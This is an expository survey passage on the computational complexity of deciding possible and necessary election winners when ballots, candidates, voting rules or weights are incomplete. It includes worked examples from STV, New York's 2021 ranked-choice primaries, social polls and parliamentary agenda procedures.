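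Those votes come from two candidates per triple, called "yes" and "no". Exactly one of the two drops out in the early rounds, and the other inherits enough votes to be safe. If "yes" drops out, the triple is selected and each of its elements gains two votes. If "no" drops out, d gains two votes.

| Triples selected | Votes for elements 1 to 6 | Votes for d | Next to drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 36, 36, 36, 36, 36, 36 | 36 | w, so c wins |
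| {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} | 36, 38, 38, 36, 34, 34 | 36 | 5 or 6, so c loses |
| All three | 36, 38, 38, 38, 36, 36 | 34 | d, so c loses |

The absent ballot determines the selection. Each triple has another pair of candidates, who start tied with very few votes. The ballot lists one candidate from each pair, in the order of the triples, followed by c.

1. The ballot's single vote lifts the first candidate it names above that candidate's partner, so the partner drops out.
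2. The partner's votes tip the balance between "yes" and "no" for the first triple, and one of these two drops out.
3. The named candidate is now in last place and drops out as well. The ballot passes to the next name on its list, where it decides the second triple in the same way.

With n triples, one ballot therefore involves n decisions in a row, which can be made in 2ⁿ ways. Candidate c can win exactly when one of these ways results in an exact cover.

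Researchers who study manipulation welcome such results because they hope that hard computations will protect elections from strategic voters, but the protection may be weak. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, sampled random and real elections with one manipulator. In almost all of them, it was easy to find a successful ballot or to prove that none existed. This also helps officials who want to know whether a late ballot matters.

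### Absent ballots that list only a few favourites

The STV proof needs a long ballot, with one name for every triple, but many real elections allow only a few names. *Determining Winners in Elections with Absent Votes* (Han, Marian and Xia, 2024) studies **top-truncated ballots**, on which voters rank their favourites and place everyone else below them. Each voter ranks exactly ℓ candidates in one version and at most ℓ in the other.

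If the number of names on each ballot, ℓ, and the number of absent ballots, t, are both fixed, the problem is in P for every rule that treats voters alike and whose winner is easy to compute. With m candidates, there are at most mˡ ways to fill in one ballot, so t absent ballots allow at most mᵗˡ combinations. For 20 candidates and three names per ballot, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible ballots. Two absent ballots then allow about 47 million combinations, and a computer can try them all.

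This differs from full rankings, where one absent vote is enough to make the problem hard under STV. Han and colleagues claim the same contrast for a fixed number of candidates, but there it holds only for weighted votes. When all votes count equally, the problem is also easy for full rankings of a fixed number of candidates, as they note in their review of earlier work.

If neither number is fixed, the results depend on the rule:

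| Rule | Ballots with exactly ℓ names, ℓ ≥ 2 |
|---|---|
| STV | NP-complete |
| Maximin | NP-complete |
| Copeland | NP-complete |
| Scoring rules with equal points for places 2 to ℓ | P |
| Other scoring rules | Open |

For STV, Han and colleagues adapt Bartholdi and Orlin's proof. A short ballot cannot decide every triple in turn, so they use one absent ballot for each triple in the cover. The "yes" and "no" candidates start tied, and "yes" survives unless an absent ballot supports "no". For |E| elements, there are |E|/3 absent ballots, which can select at most |E|/3 triples.

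The proofs for maximin and Copeland limit the number of triples in a similar way. Candidate c has to be on every absent ballot, which leaves ℓ − 1 places on each. There are just enough absent ballots for these places to hold |E|/3 candidates who represent triples. Each of these candidates takes support from the three elements in its triple, and c wins only if every element loses some support.

For scoring rules, c again goes first on every absent ballot. If the remaining places are all worth the same number of points, a flow network can distribute them among the rivals. This covers every scoring rule with ℓ = 2, because each ballot then has only one place left to fill.

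When voters may rank only some of the candidates, the way the rule scores short ballots also matters. Take the vector (8, 2, 1) and a ballot that names only c. If c gets the full 8 points, the problem is trivial, because all absent voters can name c alone, giving no one else any points. Some rules discourage short ballots by giving c only 1 point in this case. A supporter must then name two more candidates to give c all 8 points, and those two gain 2 points and 1 point. Han and colleagues solve this version only if places 2 to ℓ are worth the same.

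### Ranked-choice counts in New York

Americans usually call STV with a single winner **ranked-choice voting**. Its results are often slow because a few late ballots can change who is eliminated first, which can change every later round. San Francisco took a week to settle its 2018 mayoral election, and New York took a month to certify its June 2021 primaries.

*Identifying Possible Winners in Ranked Choice Voting Elections with Outstanding Ballots* (Jelvani and Marian, 2022) presents an algorithm that finds every candidate who can still win. It goes through the orders in which candidates might be eliminated and checks whether the outstanding ballots could produce each one, rather than trying every possible way of filling in those ballots.

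Suppose 95 ballots are known and 10 are absent. Candidate *a* has 40 first places, *b* has 30 and *c* has 25. Of *b*'s voters, 18 rank *c* second and 12 rank *a* second. Of *c*'s voters, 20 rank *b* second and 5 rank *a* second. If we count only the known ballots, *c* drops out and *b* beats *a* by 50 to 45.

To test whether b could drop out first and a second, the algorithm uses as few absent ballots as possible:

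1. Candidate b must be in last place, so c needs 31 votes. That takes six absent ballots.
2. Once b is out, c has 31 + 18 = 49 votes and a has 40 + 12 = 52. For a to drop out, c needs 53 votes, which takes four more absent ballots.

This uses exactly ten ballots, so c can still win. The other orders show that a can win too:

| Drops out first | Drops out second | Winner | Absent ballots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
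| c | a | b | 0 |
| c | b | a | 6 |
| b | c | a | 6 |
| b | a | c | 10 |
| a | b or c | c or b | More than 10 |

The last row shows how the algorithm shortens the search. For a to drop out first, b alone would need 11 more votes. The algorithm therefore rejects every order that begins with a without looking at later rounds. With 13 candidates, there are more than six billion possible orders, and in the worst case the algorithm still has to try them all.

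When a candidate drops out, the absent ballots assigned to her become free again and can name someone else if they have room for another name. New York allows five names and San Francisco ten, while some Australian elections require voters to rank everyone. With a limit, it matters which ballots support which candidates, because a ballot with one place left is best used on a candidate who will stay in the race for a long time. The published procedure takes any free ballot, so in principle it could reject an elimination order that a better assignment would make possible.

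Jelvani and Marian tested the algorithm on the 2021 primaries, treating in-person ballots as known and all others as absent. Of the 52 races with more than two candidates, 21, or about 40%, had only one possible winner on election night. In nine of these, the winner already had more than half of the known first choices and a lead that the absent ballots could not overturn. The other 12 were less obvious. In the race for the 40th council district, for example, Rita Joseph had only 25% of first choices and two rivals had about 20% each, but nobody else could win.

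The race for the 29th council district in Queens was less clear, because all nine candidates could still win with 13,848 ballots known and 6,886 absent.

First-choice totals alone can be misleading about who can still win. In the primary for Brooklyn borough president, Robert Cornegy was second on election night but could no longer win, while Jo Anne Simon, who was third, still could. In the 36th council district, Chi Ossé and Henry Butler were the last two candidates in a later count of in-person ballots. But only Tahirah Moore, who was one vote behind Butler in first choices, could still beat Ossé.

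For each possible winner, the algorithm also reports the smallest number of absent ballots she would need in her most favourable order. In the mayoral primary, which had 165,689 absent ballots, three candidates could still win:

| Candidate | Share of first choices | Absent ballots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Adams | 32% | 0 |
| Kathryn Garcia | 20% | 15,776 |
| Maya Wiley | 22% | 66,440 |

Garcia needed far fewer ballots than Wiley, although Garcia had fewer first choices. These numbers are minimums, and reaching them would not guarantee a win. Adams, who eventually won, could have won without any of the uncounted ballots, for instance if they had all gone to minor candidates.

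Most races with fewer than eight candidates took seconds, and all took less than two minutes. To finish within two hours on seven larger races, including the mayoral primary, Jelvani and Marian removed candidates with less than 5% of first choices. They note that nobody with so few first choices has ever won such an election. But absent ballots made up 17% of the total in the mayoral race, enough in theory to raise a minor candidate's share substantially, so the list of possible winners is not strictly proved for these seven races. Only two of the seven are among the 21 settled races.

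The algorithm needs the full rankings on the known ballots, but New York published only first choices on election night in both 2021 and 2025. According to Hutchinson and Mohamud (2025), in *Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries*, the city released no ranked-choice count for a week in 2025 because its Board of Elections waits for all absentee ballots. About 80% of cities with ranked-choice voting publish a preliminary count within 24 hours. FairVote, which published the report and campaigns for ranked-choice voting, urges New York to do the same.

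The delay attracted little attention in 2025 because Andrew Cuomo conceded the mayoral primary on election night. Zohran Mamdani led him by 44% to 37% in first choices and later won the final round by 56% to 44%. An earlier preliminary count would have helped in a closer race, but such a count follows only one order of elimination and, as the 36th district shows, can point to the wrong challenger.

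### When later voters may oppose c

Now suppose that the remaining voters are split, with some supporting c and the rest trying to stop it. In the plurality election, a has 35 votes, b has 28 and c has 17, with 20 to come. Let s be the number of remaining voters who support c. The opponents do best by voting for a, the current leader. Supporters can therefore guarantee c at least a tie exactly when 17 + s ≥ 35 + (20 − s), that is, when s is at least 19. For the same guarantee, b needs 14 supporters among the last 20 voters, and a needs only 7.

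Under plurality, the order in which people vote makes no difference, but under 2-approval it can. Suppose there are four candidates, c, x, y and z, and opponents and supporters of c take turns voting. If the first opponent approves x and y, the next supporter must approve c and z to keep all four candidates tied. If the next opponent then approves y and z, the next supporter must approve c and x. A supporter who had to choose before seeing the opponent's vote could not know which rival to approve along with c.

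Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2012) study elections of this kind in *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections*. They ask whether a coalition can guarantee a good result when its members see all earlier ballots and know who has yet to vote, but not how the others will vote. If supporters and opponents take turns, the question is whether there is a ballot for the first supporter such that, for every ballot of the first opponent, there is a ballot for the second supporter such that, for every ballot of the second opponent, and so on, c wins.

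A mate-in-three chess problem has the same structure. Its solution must work against every reply, so a single winning line is not enough. Similarly, one completion in which c wins no longer proves that the answer is yes.

The **polynomial hierarchy** classifies problems by how many times "there is" and "for all" alternate before a condition that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP and coNP form its first level, and each further alternation moves a problem up one level. **PSPACE** is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains the whole hierarchy and also problems in which the number of alternations grows with the input.

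| Question | Form | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Can c still win? | There is | NP |
| Is c certain to win? | For all | coNP |
| Can one supporter guarantee that c wins, whatever later voters do? | There is, for all | Second level |
| Can k supporters do so, with opponents voting after each? | k times "there is, for all" | Level 2k |
| Can any number of supporters do so? | No fixed limit | PSPACE |

If P = NP, every level of the hierarchy collapses into P. Nobody has proved that any two levels differ, or even that PSPACE is larger than P, but most researchers expect both.

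The table gives upper limits for every rule whose winner is easy to compute. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that some rules reach these limits, making the problem complete for level 2k or for PSPACE. But they designed these artificial rules for the proof. One candidate's name encodes a logical formula, and the ballots set its variables to true or false. If the formula is true, everybody wins, and otherwise nobody does. The result shows that the problem can be hard even when the winner is easy to compute, but it reveals little about the rules people actually use.

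The problem is in P for several of those voting rules. Under k-approval, we can simulate the rest of the vote. Each supporter approves c and the k − 1 rivals with the fewest approvals so far, and each opponent approves the k rivals with the most. The supporters can guarantee that c wins or ties exactly when c does so in this simulation. A similar method works if each voter vetoes k candidates.

Weights can make even plurality hard. Weighted plurality is still in P if a shared win is enough. But suppose the coalition only wants either one of two candidates to win outright. The remaining voters can prevent this exactly when their weights allow a tie. Checking for a tie includes number partition as a special case, so the coalition's problem is coNP-hard.

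When nobody knows the order of the remaining voters, the problem's upper limit drops to the second level of the hierarchy, even though the coalition must then succeed in every order. The worst order for the coalition is the one in which all its members vote first, because they cannot react to the other voters' choices. If they can guarantee success in that order, they can do so in any other, so the problem can be stated with only one "there is" and one "for all".

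### Social polls

The order of voting can also decide the result when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In *Possible and Necessary Winner Problem in Social Polls*, Gaspers, Naroditskiy and colleagues (2014) consider polls on social networks, where people see how their friends have voted. Each voter has a favourite among a few acceptable candidates. If more than half of her friends who have already voted chose the same acceptable candidate, she votes for that candidate too. Otherwise she votes for her favourite. The candidate with the most votes wins.

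In this model, all preferences are known and only the order of voting is undecided, so the possible orders replace completions. An organiser who decides when to invite each person can therefore get c elected if and only if c is a possible winner.

Suppose two friends both accept x and y, but one prefers x and the other prefers y. Whoever votes first chooses her favourite, and the other votes the same way, so either x or y gets both votes.

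Gaspers and colleagues use such pairs to encode satisfiability. For each variable p, one pair gives two votes to either the "p is true" candidate or the "p is false" candidate. Each of these candidates already has three certain votes, and c has five. The candidate who receives the pair's votes therefore also has five and can't gain another without overtaking c, and the other candidate's condition counts as holding.

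A clause with three conditions has its own candidate and three more pairs of friends, one for each condition. Each pair gives either both its votes to the clause's candidate or one vote to that candidate and one to the condition's candidate. If all three pairs give both votes to the clause's candidate, that candidate has six votes and beats c. For c to win or tie, at least one pair must therefore give a vote to a condition's candidate who can take another vote without beating c, and this is possible only if the condition holds. So c can win or tie exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every clause.

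In this election, nobody has more than one friend, yet finding possible winners is NP-complete. The construction needs many candidates, however. Gaspers and colleagues found that the difficulty depends on both the number of candidates and the shape of the network:

| Candidates | Network | Possible winner | Necessary winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Close to a tree | P | P |
| Fixed number | Any | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
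| Any number | Close to a tree | NP-complete | P |

The table assumes that all votes have equal weight. A network is "close to a tree" if its treewidth, a standard measure of how far it is from being a tree, stays below a fixed limit. For such networks, the algorithm for possible winners works through the network piece by piece and records which totals the candidates can reach. When the network is a tree and each of n voters accepts two of three candidates, the number of steps grows roughly like n¹¹. To find necessary winners, it is enough to compare a candidate with one rival at a time, as usual, so the number of candidates causes no difficulty.

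## What if the candidates or the rule are not settled when people vote?

Suppose a committee has ranked the grant proposals it received when a few more arrive late. The ballots rank only the old candidates. Under the common rules a newcomer can always win, because every voter might put it first, and for the same reason an old candidate is hardly ever certain to win. The remaining question is which old candidates can still win. An applicant who learns that her proposal cannot win could send it to another funder straight away.

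### One newcomer or two

*Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* gives an example with 12 voters under plurality. Candidates a, b and c have five, four and three first places when a newcomer y joins. Ties go to a before b, to b before c, and to c before any newcomer. Newcomers cannot give an old candidate more first places, but they can take some away:

| | Before | b wins | c tries with one newcomer | c wins with two newcomers |
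|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| y | – | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| z | – | – | – | 2 |

Candidate b wins if two, three or four of a's voters switch to y. If four switch, y ties with b at four first places, but b wins the tie. For c to win, a and b must both fall to two first places, because c loses any tie with either of them. This would require five voters to switch to y, who would then win. With a second newcomer z, three of these voters can switch to y and two to z, and c then wins its tie with y.

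If c only has to share first place, one newcomer is enough, because all four candidates can finish with three votes. *New Candidates Welcome!* (Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues, 2010) proves the general condition. With t newcomers, c can at least share the win under plurality exactly when its rivals' leads over it add up to no more than t times c's own score. Here the leads, 2 and 1, add up to c's score of 3. Under veto, any old candidate can at least share the win, since a newcomer can take last place on every ballot that now ranks that candidate last.

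### Three newcomers under 3-approval

Under k-approval, a single newcomer can push only the candidate in place k out of the approved places on each ballot. Candidate c can therefore share the win if each rival ahead of c is in place k on enough ballots to lose its lead, and the leads add up to no more than c's score. The second condition is needed because the newcomer gains every point the rivals lose. Two newcomers can push out only the candidates in the last two approved places. Chevaleyre and colleagues translate this case into 2-approval, which they solve with a flow network for any number of newcomers.

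| | One newcomer | Two newcomers | Three or more (fixed number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality and 2-approval | P | P | P |
| k-approval, k ≥ 3 | P | P | NP-complete |

The hardness proof for 3-approval uses 3-Dimensional Matching, in which q triples must cover every element of the sets X, Y and Z exactly once. Each triple (x, y, z) becomes a ballot that ranks x first, y second and z third. Candidate c has q points and every element has q + 1, so each element must lose a point.

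1. Wherever a candidate from X has a point, it is at the top of the ballot. It loses the point only if all three newcomers go above it.
2. There are q candidates in X, so this must happen on at least q ballots. No newcomer can afford more than q points, so it happens on exactly q.
3. The candidates in Y and Z must lose their points on the same q ballots. Each ballot holds at most one candidate from each set, so the q ballots match q triples that cover everything.

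The problem becomes easy again when there are k newcomers for every voter. Each ballot can then have its own set of newcomers, so no newcomer gets more than one point. Candidate c can then share the win exactly when at least one voter already approves c.

### Why Borda becomes easy

Under Borda, the possible-winner problem is NP-complete for arbitrary partial votes and even for two absent votes. With new candidates, it is in P, because placing all the newcomers directly below c, the candidate being tested, on every ballot is best for c against every rival at once.

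Each newcomer below c on a ballot gives c one more point. A rival above c gains the same point, so its lead on that ballot doesn't change, and a rival below c gains nothing. With t newcomers, c therefore gains t points on a rival for each ballot that ranks c above that rival. The newcomers can't beat c, since they are below it on every ballot, so c can share the win exactly when its gain on each rival is at least that rival's original lead.

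In an example by Chevaleyre and colleagues, with the letters changed, three voters rank badc and one ranks cadb:

| | Points now | Lead over c | Ballots with c above | Points with six newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 9 | 6 | 1 | 27 |
| a | 8 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| d | 4 | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| c | 3 | – | – | 27 |

Candidate c is last now, but with six new candidates it ties with b. Candidate d has more points than c but can never win, because all four voters rank a above d. If the number of new candidates is unlimited, an original candidate can win under Borda exactly when no single rival is ranked above it on every ballot.

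The argument works for every scoring rule in which the drop in points from one place to the next never shrinks further down the ballot. It fails for (3, 2, 1, 0, ..., 0), where the drop shrinks from 1 to 0. Under this rule the problem is NP-complete with a single newcomer. A newcomer at the top of the ballot xyz takes one point from each of x, y and z, which would require three newcomers under 3-approval. *Computational Complexity of Two Variants of the Possible Winner Problem* (Baumeister, Roos and Rothe, 2011) extends the result to all vectors that start with three different positive values, the last of them 1, followed by zeros. It also shows that the problem is NP-complete for plurality with weighted votes, even with only two old candidates and one newcomer.

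### Bucklin, Copeland and maximin

Xia, Lang and Monnot (2011), in *Possible Winners When New Alternatives Join*, study rules other than scoring rules. For Bucklin, they prove that the problem is NP-complete even with three newcomers, whether c must win alone or may share the win. The proof resembles the one for 3-approval. There are 2q + 1 voters, and each element is in the top L places on q + 1 ballots, a bare majority. Candidate c reaches a majority only at place L + 1, so every element must drop out of the top L at least once. The three newcomers can push out a whole triple at a time, but each can be in the top L on at most q ballots.

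For maximin and for the version of Copeland in which a tie earns nothing, the problem is NP-complete even with one newcomer. In the election constructed for the Copeland proof, every rival starts one win ahead of c, so c must beat the newcomer and no rival may do so. But placing the newcomer below c on a ballot also places her below everyone ranked above c. On the ballot for a triple, only the triple's elements are below c, so a newcomer placed directly below c is still above those three. For no element to beat her, the ballots that place her directly below c must together cover all the elements.

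For plurality with runoff, the problem is in P even if c must win alone, a case that is NP-complete for arbitrary partial votes.

Missing candidates and missing votes make different rules hard:

| Rule | Arbitrary partial votes | New candidates | Absent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality and veto | P | P | P |
| 2-approval | NP-complete | P | P |
| k-approval, k ≥ 3 | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
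| Borda | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Bucklin | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Maximin | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Copeland, a tie worth 0 | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

If voters may approve as many candidates as they like, the answer depends on how they react to newcomers. Xia and colleagues compare three assumptions:

- **Voters keep their old approvals.** Only the current winners can still win, since the old candidates' scores do not change.
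- **Voters may drop some old approvals if they approve a newcomer.** The problem is NP-complete.
- **Voters may also become less demanding.** Someone who dislikes red meat might approve tofu and fish but not chicken, then approve chicken too once beef and mutton join the menu. Every old candidate can now share the win, because all voters might come to approve it.

The triples {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4} show why the second assumption makes the problem hard. Suppose each triple is approved by a different voter, a fourth voter approves only c, and one new candidate joins. Candidate c has one approval, so for c to win, no other candidate may have more. The new candidate can therefore replace the approvals on only one ballot. That ballot has to be the one for {2, 3, 4}, and the two remaining triples form the exact cover.

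### Clones

Voters' opinions of a newcomer are sometimes fairly predictable, as when the newcomer is a clone of an existing candidate. **Clones** are candidates so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other, though not necessarily in the same order. Only the order of the clones among themselves is then unknown.

In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) retell a story by the economist Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced the idea of cloning. At 12, Tideman was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

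He was also lucky. If Charlotte's voters would otherwise have chosen Michelle, the two friends had 23 votes between them. Tideman could win alone only if those votes split 12 to 11, and he would have tied if they split 13 to 10. If each voter was equally likely to rank the clones in any order, as Elkind and colleagues assume, his chance of winning or tying was about 60%.

Cloning can also help the cloned candidate, no matter how voters order the clones. In another example by Elkind and colleagues, customers vote for their two favourite cameras. Sixty percent rank Sony first, Nikon second and Kodak last, and the rest have the opposite ranking. Nikon wins because everybody votes for it. But if the list includes two similar Sony models, the 60% vote for both of them, Nikon's share falls to 40%, and a Sony wins.

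A rule is **clone-proof** if cloning a candidate a never changes the result, except that one of a's clones may win in a's place. *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* makes this precise for rules that always elect one candidate. If someone other than a won before the cloning, she must remain the only possible winner. If a won, every possible winner must be a or one of its clones. Plurality fails this test in the class election, and 2-approval fails it in the camera vote. Borda fails it too, since the six newcomers directly below c in the Borda example could all be clones of c. Tideman's plan would have failed under STV, because the less popular friend would have had at most 11 votes and dropped out, leaving the other with 23.

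For a rule that is not clone-proof, a campaign manager might ask which candidates to clone and how many times. Xia and colleagues report that deciding whether cloning can succeed for at least one ordering of the clones is in P for Borda, maximin and plurality with runoff, but NP-complete for Copeland and for k-approval with k ≥ 2. The problem is thus easier for maximin when the new candidates are clones than when they are ordinary newcomers, but harder for 2-approval.

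### When the rule is open

Now suppose that all the candidates and ballots are known but the voting rule is not. Baumeister and colleagues ask whether c wins under at least one rule from a given family. One of their examples, with a and c exchanged, has 12 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | acb |
| 2 | bca |
| 1 | bac |
| 3 | cba |

Under plurality, a wins with six points, and b and c have three each. Under Borda, c wins with 14 points to a's 13 and b's 9. With three candidates, we can write every scoring vector as (1, s, 0), with s between 0 and 1. Candidate c then has 3 + 8s points and a has 6 + s, so c wins or ties exactly when s is at least 3/7.

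Baumeister and colleagues suggest that hiding the rule may discourage strategic voting. If the last three voters knew the rule was plurality, they could rank bca instead of cba to tie their second choice, b, with a. But if the rule turned out to be Borda, the same switch would elect a, their least favourite, when honest ballots would have elected c.

With more candidates, the scoring vector has more unknown values, and each rival adds one linear condition on them. If the values can be any numbers that never increase down the ballot, linear programming finds a suitable vector in polynomial time. The problem is NP-complete for a restricted family that Baumeister and colleagues study, in which all values are whole numbers, the last is 0 and at least one of the three before it is 1. This family includes Borda and veto.

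The proof is a reduction from the integer knapsack problem, in which one must decide how many copies of each item to pack so that the total size stays within one limit and the total value reaches another. The scores for the positions encode the numbers of copies. One rival beats c if the packed items are too large, and another beats c if they are worth too little. The score fixed at 1 prevents the vector from being rescaled, so the two limits stay fixed. The proof needs large numbers, and it assumes that the input lists each ranking once with the number of voters who hold it.

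For Copeland, the value of a tied contest may be undecided. If c has two wins and three ties and a rival has three wins and one tie, c can match the rival's score only if a tie is worth at least half a point. Comparing c with each rival gives a limit of this kind, and a computer can quickly check whether some value between 0 and 1 satisfies all the limits.

Another family of rules starts from rankings and lets the voting system decide how many of the top candidates on each ballot count as approved. The first candidate must always be approved and the last never. A candidate c does best if each ballot's approvals run from the top down to c, or include only the top candidate if c is last. Counting these approvals once shows whether c can win. In other elections, the agenda, which is the order in which candidates come to a vote, is still undecided.

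### When the weights are open

A company's shareholders may have well-known opinions about its strategy, while the number of shares each will hold at the annual meeting is still uncertain. University rankings are similar. Each criterion, such as graduation rates or faculty resources, acts as a voter that ranks the universities, and the publisher chooses the weights. Suppose one criterion with weight v ranks acb, and another with weight w ranks bca. Under Borda, a has 2v points, b has 2w and c has v + w, so c shares first place exactly when the two weights are equal.

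Baumeister, Roos and colleagues, in *The Possible Winner Problem with Uncertain Weights*, study elections in which some votes have weight 1 and the weights of the others are open. An open weight can be zero. This differs from an ordinary weighted election, where the weights are unequal but known. The complexity depends on whether the weights must be whole numbers and whether their total has a limit:

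| Rule | Whole weights, no limit on the total | Whole weights, limited total | Fractional weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, 2-approval and veto | P | P | P |
| 3-approval | P | Left open | P |
| k-approval, k ≥ 4 | P | NP-complete | P |
| Scoring rules in general, plurality with runoff | Left open | Left open | P |
| Bucklin | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Copeland and ranked pairs | NP-complete | NP-complete | Left open |

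Under k-approval with no limit on the total weight, c's supporters can give the maximum weight to every open ballot that approves c and the minimum to every other open ballot. No rival gains more than c from this. If the total weight is limited, they must choose which of the ballots approving c to favour, and this choice can encode the exact cover problem.

The earlier triples {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4} also give an example under 4-approval. For each triple, a ballot with an open weight approves c and the triple's three elements. Other ballots already give each element one point, and the open weights can total at most 2. If the ballots for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} get weight 1 each, c and all six elements have two points, so c ties for first place. Any other choice of whole weights gives some element more points than c.

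Sometimes c can win with fractional weights but not with whole ones. Suppose the triples are instead {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6}. Any two of these overlap, so there is no exact cover and c cannot win with whole weights. But if each of the four ballots gets weight 1/2, c has two points. Every element is in exactly two triples, so it gains one point and also finishes with two. Under scoring rules, the conditions on fractional weights form a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

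## What if candidates are voted on one after another?

A parliament with several versions of a bill before it rarely asks its members for full rankings. It holds a series of majority votes instead and takes the versions, which are now the candidates, in a fixed order called the **agenda**. Two procedures are common:

- Under the **successive procedure**, members accept the current candidate or go on to the next. The first candidate that more than half of them accept wins, and the voting ends. Members who vote sincerely accept a candidate only if they prefer it to everything still to come.
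- Under the **amendment procedure**, the first two candidates on the agenda face each other in a majority vote. The survivor meets the next candidate, and so on to the end of the agenda.

According to Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, the parliaments of Germany, France, Spain and Norway use the successive procedure, while those of the United Kingdom, Sweden and the United States use the amendment procedure. Their example, with the letters changed, has three members with the rankings cab, acb and bca, and the agenda c, a, b:

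| | Successive procedure | Amendment procedure |
|---|---|---|
| First vote | Only one member accepts c | c beats a by 2 to 1 |
| Second vote | a beats b by 2 to 1 | c beats b by 2 to 1 |
| Winner | a | c |

Candidate c is the Condorcet winner, and the amendment procedure always elects a Condorcet winner. Under the successive procedure, c has to defeat a and b in a single vote. One member rejects c hoping to get a, and another rejects c hoping to get b. A Condorcet winner is certain to win under the successive procedure only if it is in one of the last two places on the agenda.

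### Incomplete ballots

Bredereck and colleagues proved that the possible-winner problem is NP-complete for both procedures, even when the agenda is fixed. The amendment procedure is a voting tree that adds one new candidate per round, a case that Xia and Conitzer's proof for voting trees does not cover.

The proof for the successive procedure reduces from Independent Set. We can reuse the network of four nodes linked in a row, 1–2–3–4, in which the task is to find two that are not linked. The candidates are c, d and one candidate for each link, which we can call 12, 23 and 34. The agenda is 12, 23, 34, c, d. There are five voters, so three make a majority:

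- One voter has the same ranking as the agenda and therefore accepts every candidate in turn.
- Each node has a voter who ranks the node's own links first, then c, then the other links. She also ranks d above the other links, but d's place relative to c and her own links is open.

To beat d in the last vote, c needs two node voters to rank it above d. But such a voter also ranks her own links above d, so she accepts each of them when its turn comes. If the two voters' nodes are linked, their common link gets three votes and wins before c comes up. The remaining node voters can put d first and reject every link:

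| Node voters who rank c above d | Votes for 12 | Votes for 23 | Votes for 34 | Votes for c against d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | c |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | – | – | – | 12 |
| 1 only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | d |

So c can win exactly when the network has two unlinked nodes.

The necessary-winner problem is in P for the successive procedure. Candidate c can lose only if c does not get a majority when its turn comes or if a majority accepts an earlier candidate. The algorithm tests for a rejection of c with one completion that puts c as low as possible on every ballot. It tests for an earlier acceptance with one completion for each earlier candidate, putting that candidate as high as possible on every ballot.

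For the amendment procedure, the necessary-winner problem is coNP-complete. Whether a candidate c wins a vote depends on which rival it meets, and that depends on all the earlier votes. Bredereck and colleagues prove coNP-completeness with an election in which every completion elects either c or one particular rival. That rival is a necessary winner exactly when c is not a possible winner, so a fast test for necessary winners would also decide whether c can win, which is an NP-complete problem.

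Parties often vote as blocs, which turns a parliamentary vote into a small election with weighted votes. The possible-winner problem is then NP-complete for the successive procedure with only three candidates, as it is for the weighted voting trees discussed earlier, which include the amendment procedure. Suppose the agenda is a, b, c. Four blocs with weights 3, 4, 5 and 6 have said only that they prefer a to c, and one member with weight 1 ranks c first, b second and a last. The total weight is 19, so a majority needs 10.

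1. To stop a, blocs with a total weight of at least 9 must not put a first. Since they rank a above c, their ranking must be bac.
2. To beat b in the last vote, c needs blocs with a total weight of at least 9 to rank it above b. Their ranking must be acb.

The blocs must therefore split into two groups of equal total weight, such as 3 + 6 and 4 + 5, so this is the number partition problem again. Weights do not make the necessary-winner problem harder for the successive procedure.

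### When whole ballots are missing

Both procedures are computationally easy to manipulate. If some ballots are complete and the others are blank, we can decide in polynomial time whether the voters with blank ballots can elect c, even if votes have weights.

To help c win, the absent voters need only put c first under the successive procedure, but under the amendment procedure they may also have to help one rival eliminate another. Suppose the agenda is a, b, c. Five ballots are known: two are bac, two are acb and one is cab. Two supporters of c have yet to vote. If both vote cab, a beats b and then beats c four votes to three. If both vote cba, b beats a four to three, and then c beats b five to two.

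The algorithm of Bredereck and colleagues follows the agenda and lists the candidates who could survive each round with the absent voters' help. A newcomer joins the list if it can beat at least one candidate on it, and a listed candidate stays if it can beat the newcomer. To make c win, the absent voters can all cast the same vote, ranking c first and then the earlier survivors, starting with the most recent. With partial votes, however, supporting c against one rival may force a voter to support another candidate too.

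In the journal version of the paper, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2017) compare the successive procedure with STV, which also removes candidates one at a time. If the agenda follows the order in which STV eliminates the candidates, the successive procedure elects the STV winner. The problem is hard under STV because a single absent vote can change the order of elimination, whereas it cannot change a fixed agenda.

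An easy computation does not mean that a small group can succeed. In the 2015 paper, Bredereck and colleagues took 314 elections with complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and computed how many extra voters each losing candidate would need. PrefLib records no agendas, so they tried every agenda for up to eight candidates and random ones for larger elections. If an election has n voters, n + 1 extra votes are always enough. The table gives the average number needed as a percentage of n + 1:

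| | Up to 8 candidates | 9 or more candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Successive, all losing candidates | 45.5% | 94.5% |
| Successive, the easiest to elect | 26.3% | 38.6% |
| Amendment, all losing candidates | 40.2% | 92.4% |
| Amendment, the easiest to elect | 22.1% | 38.5% |

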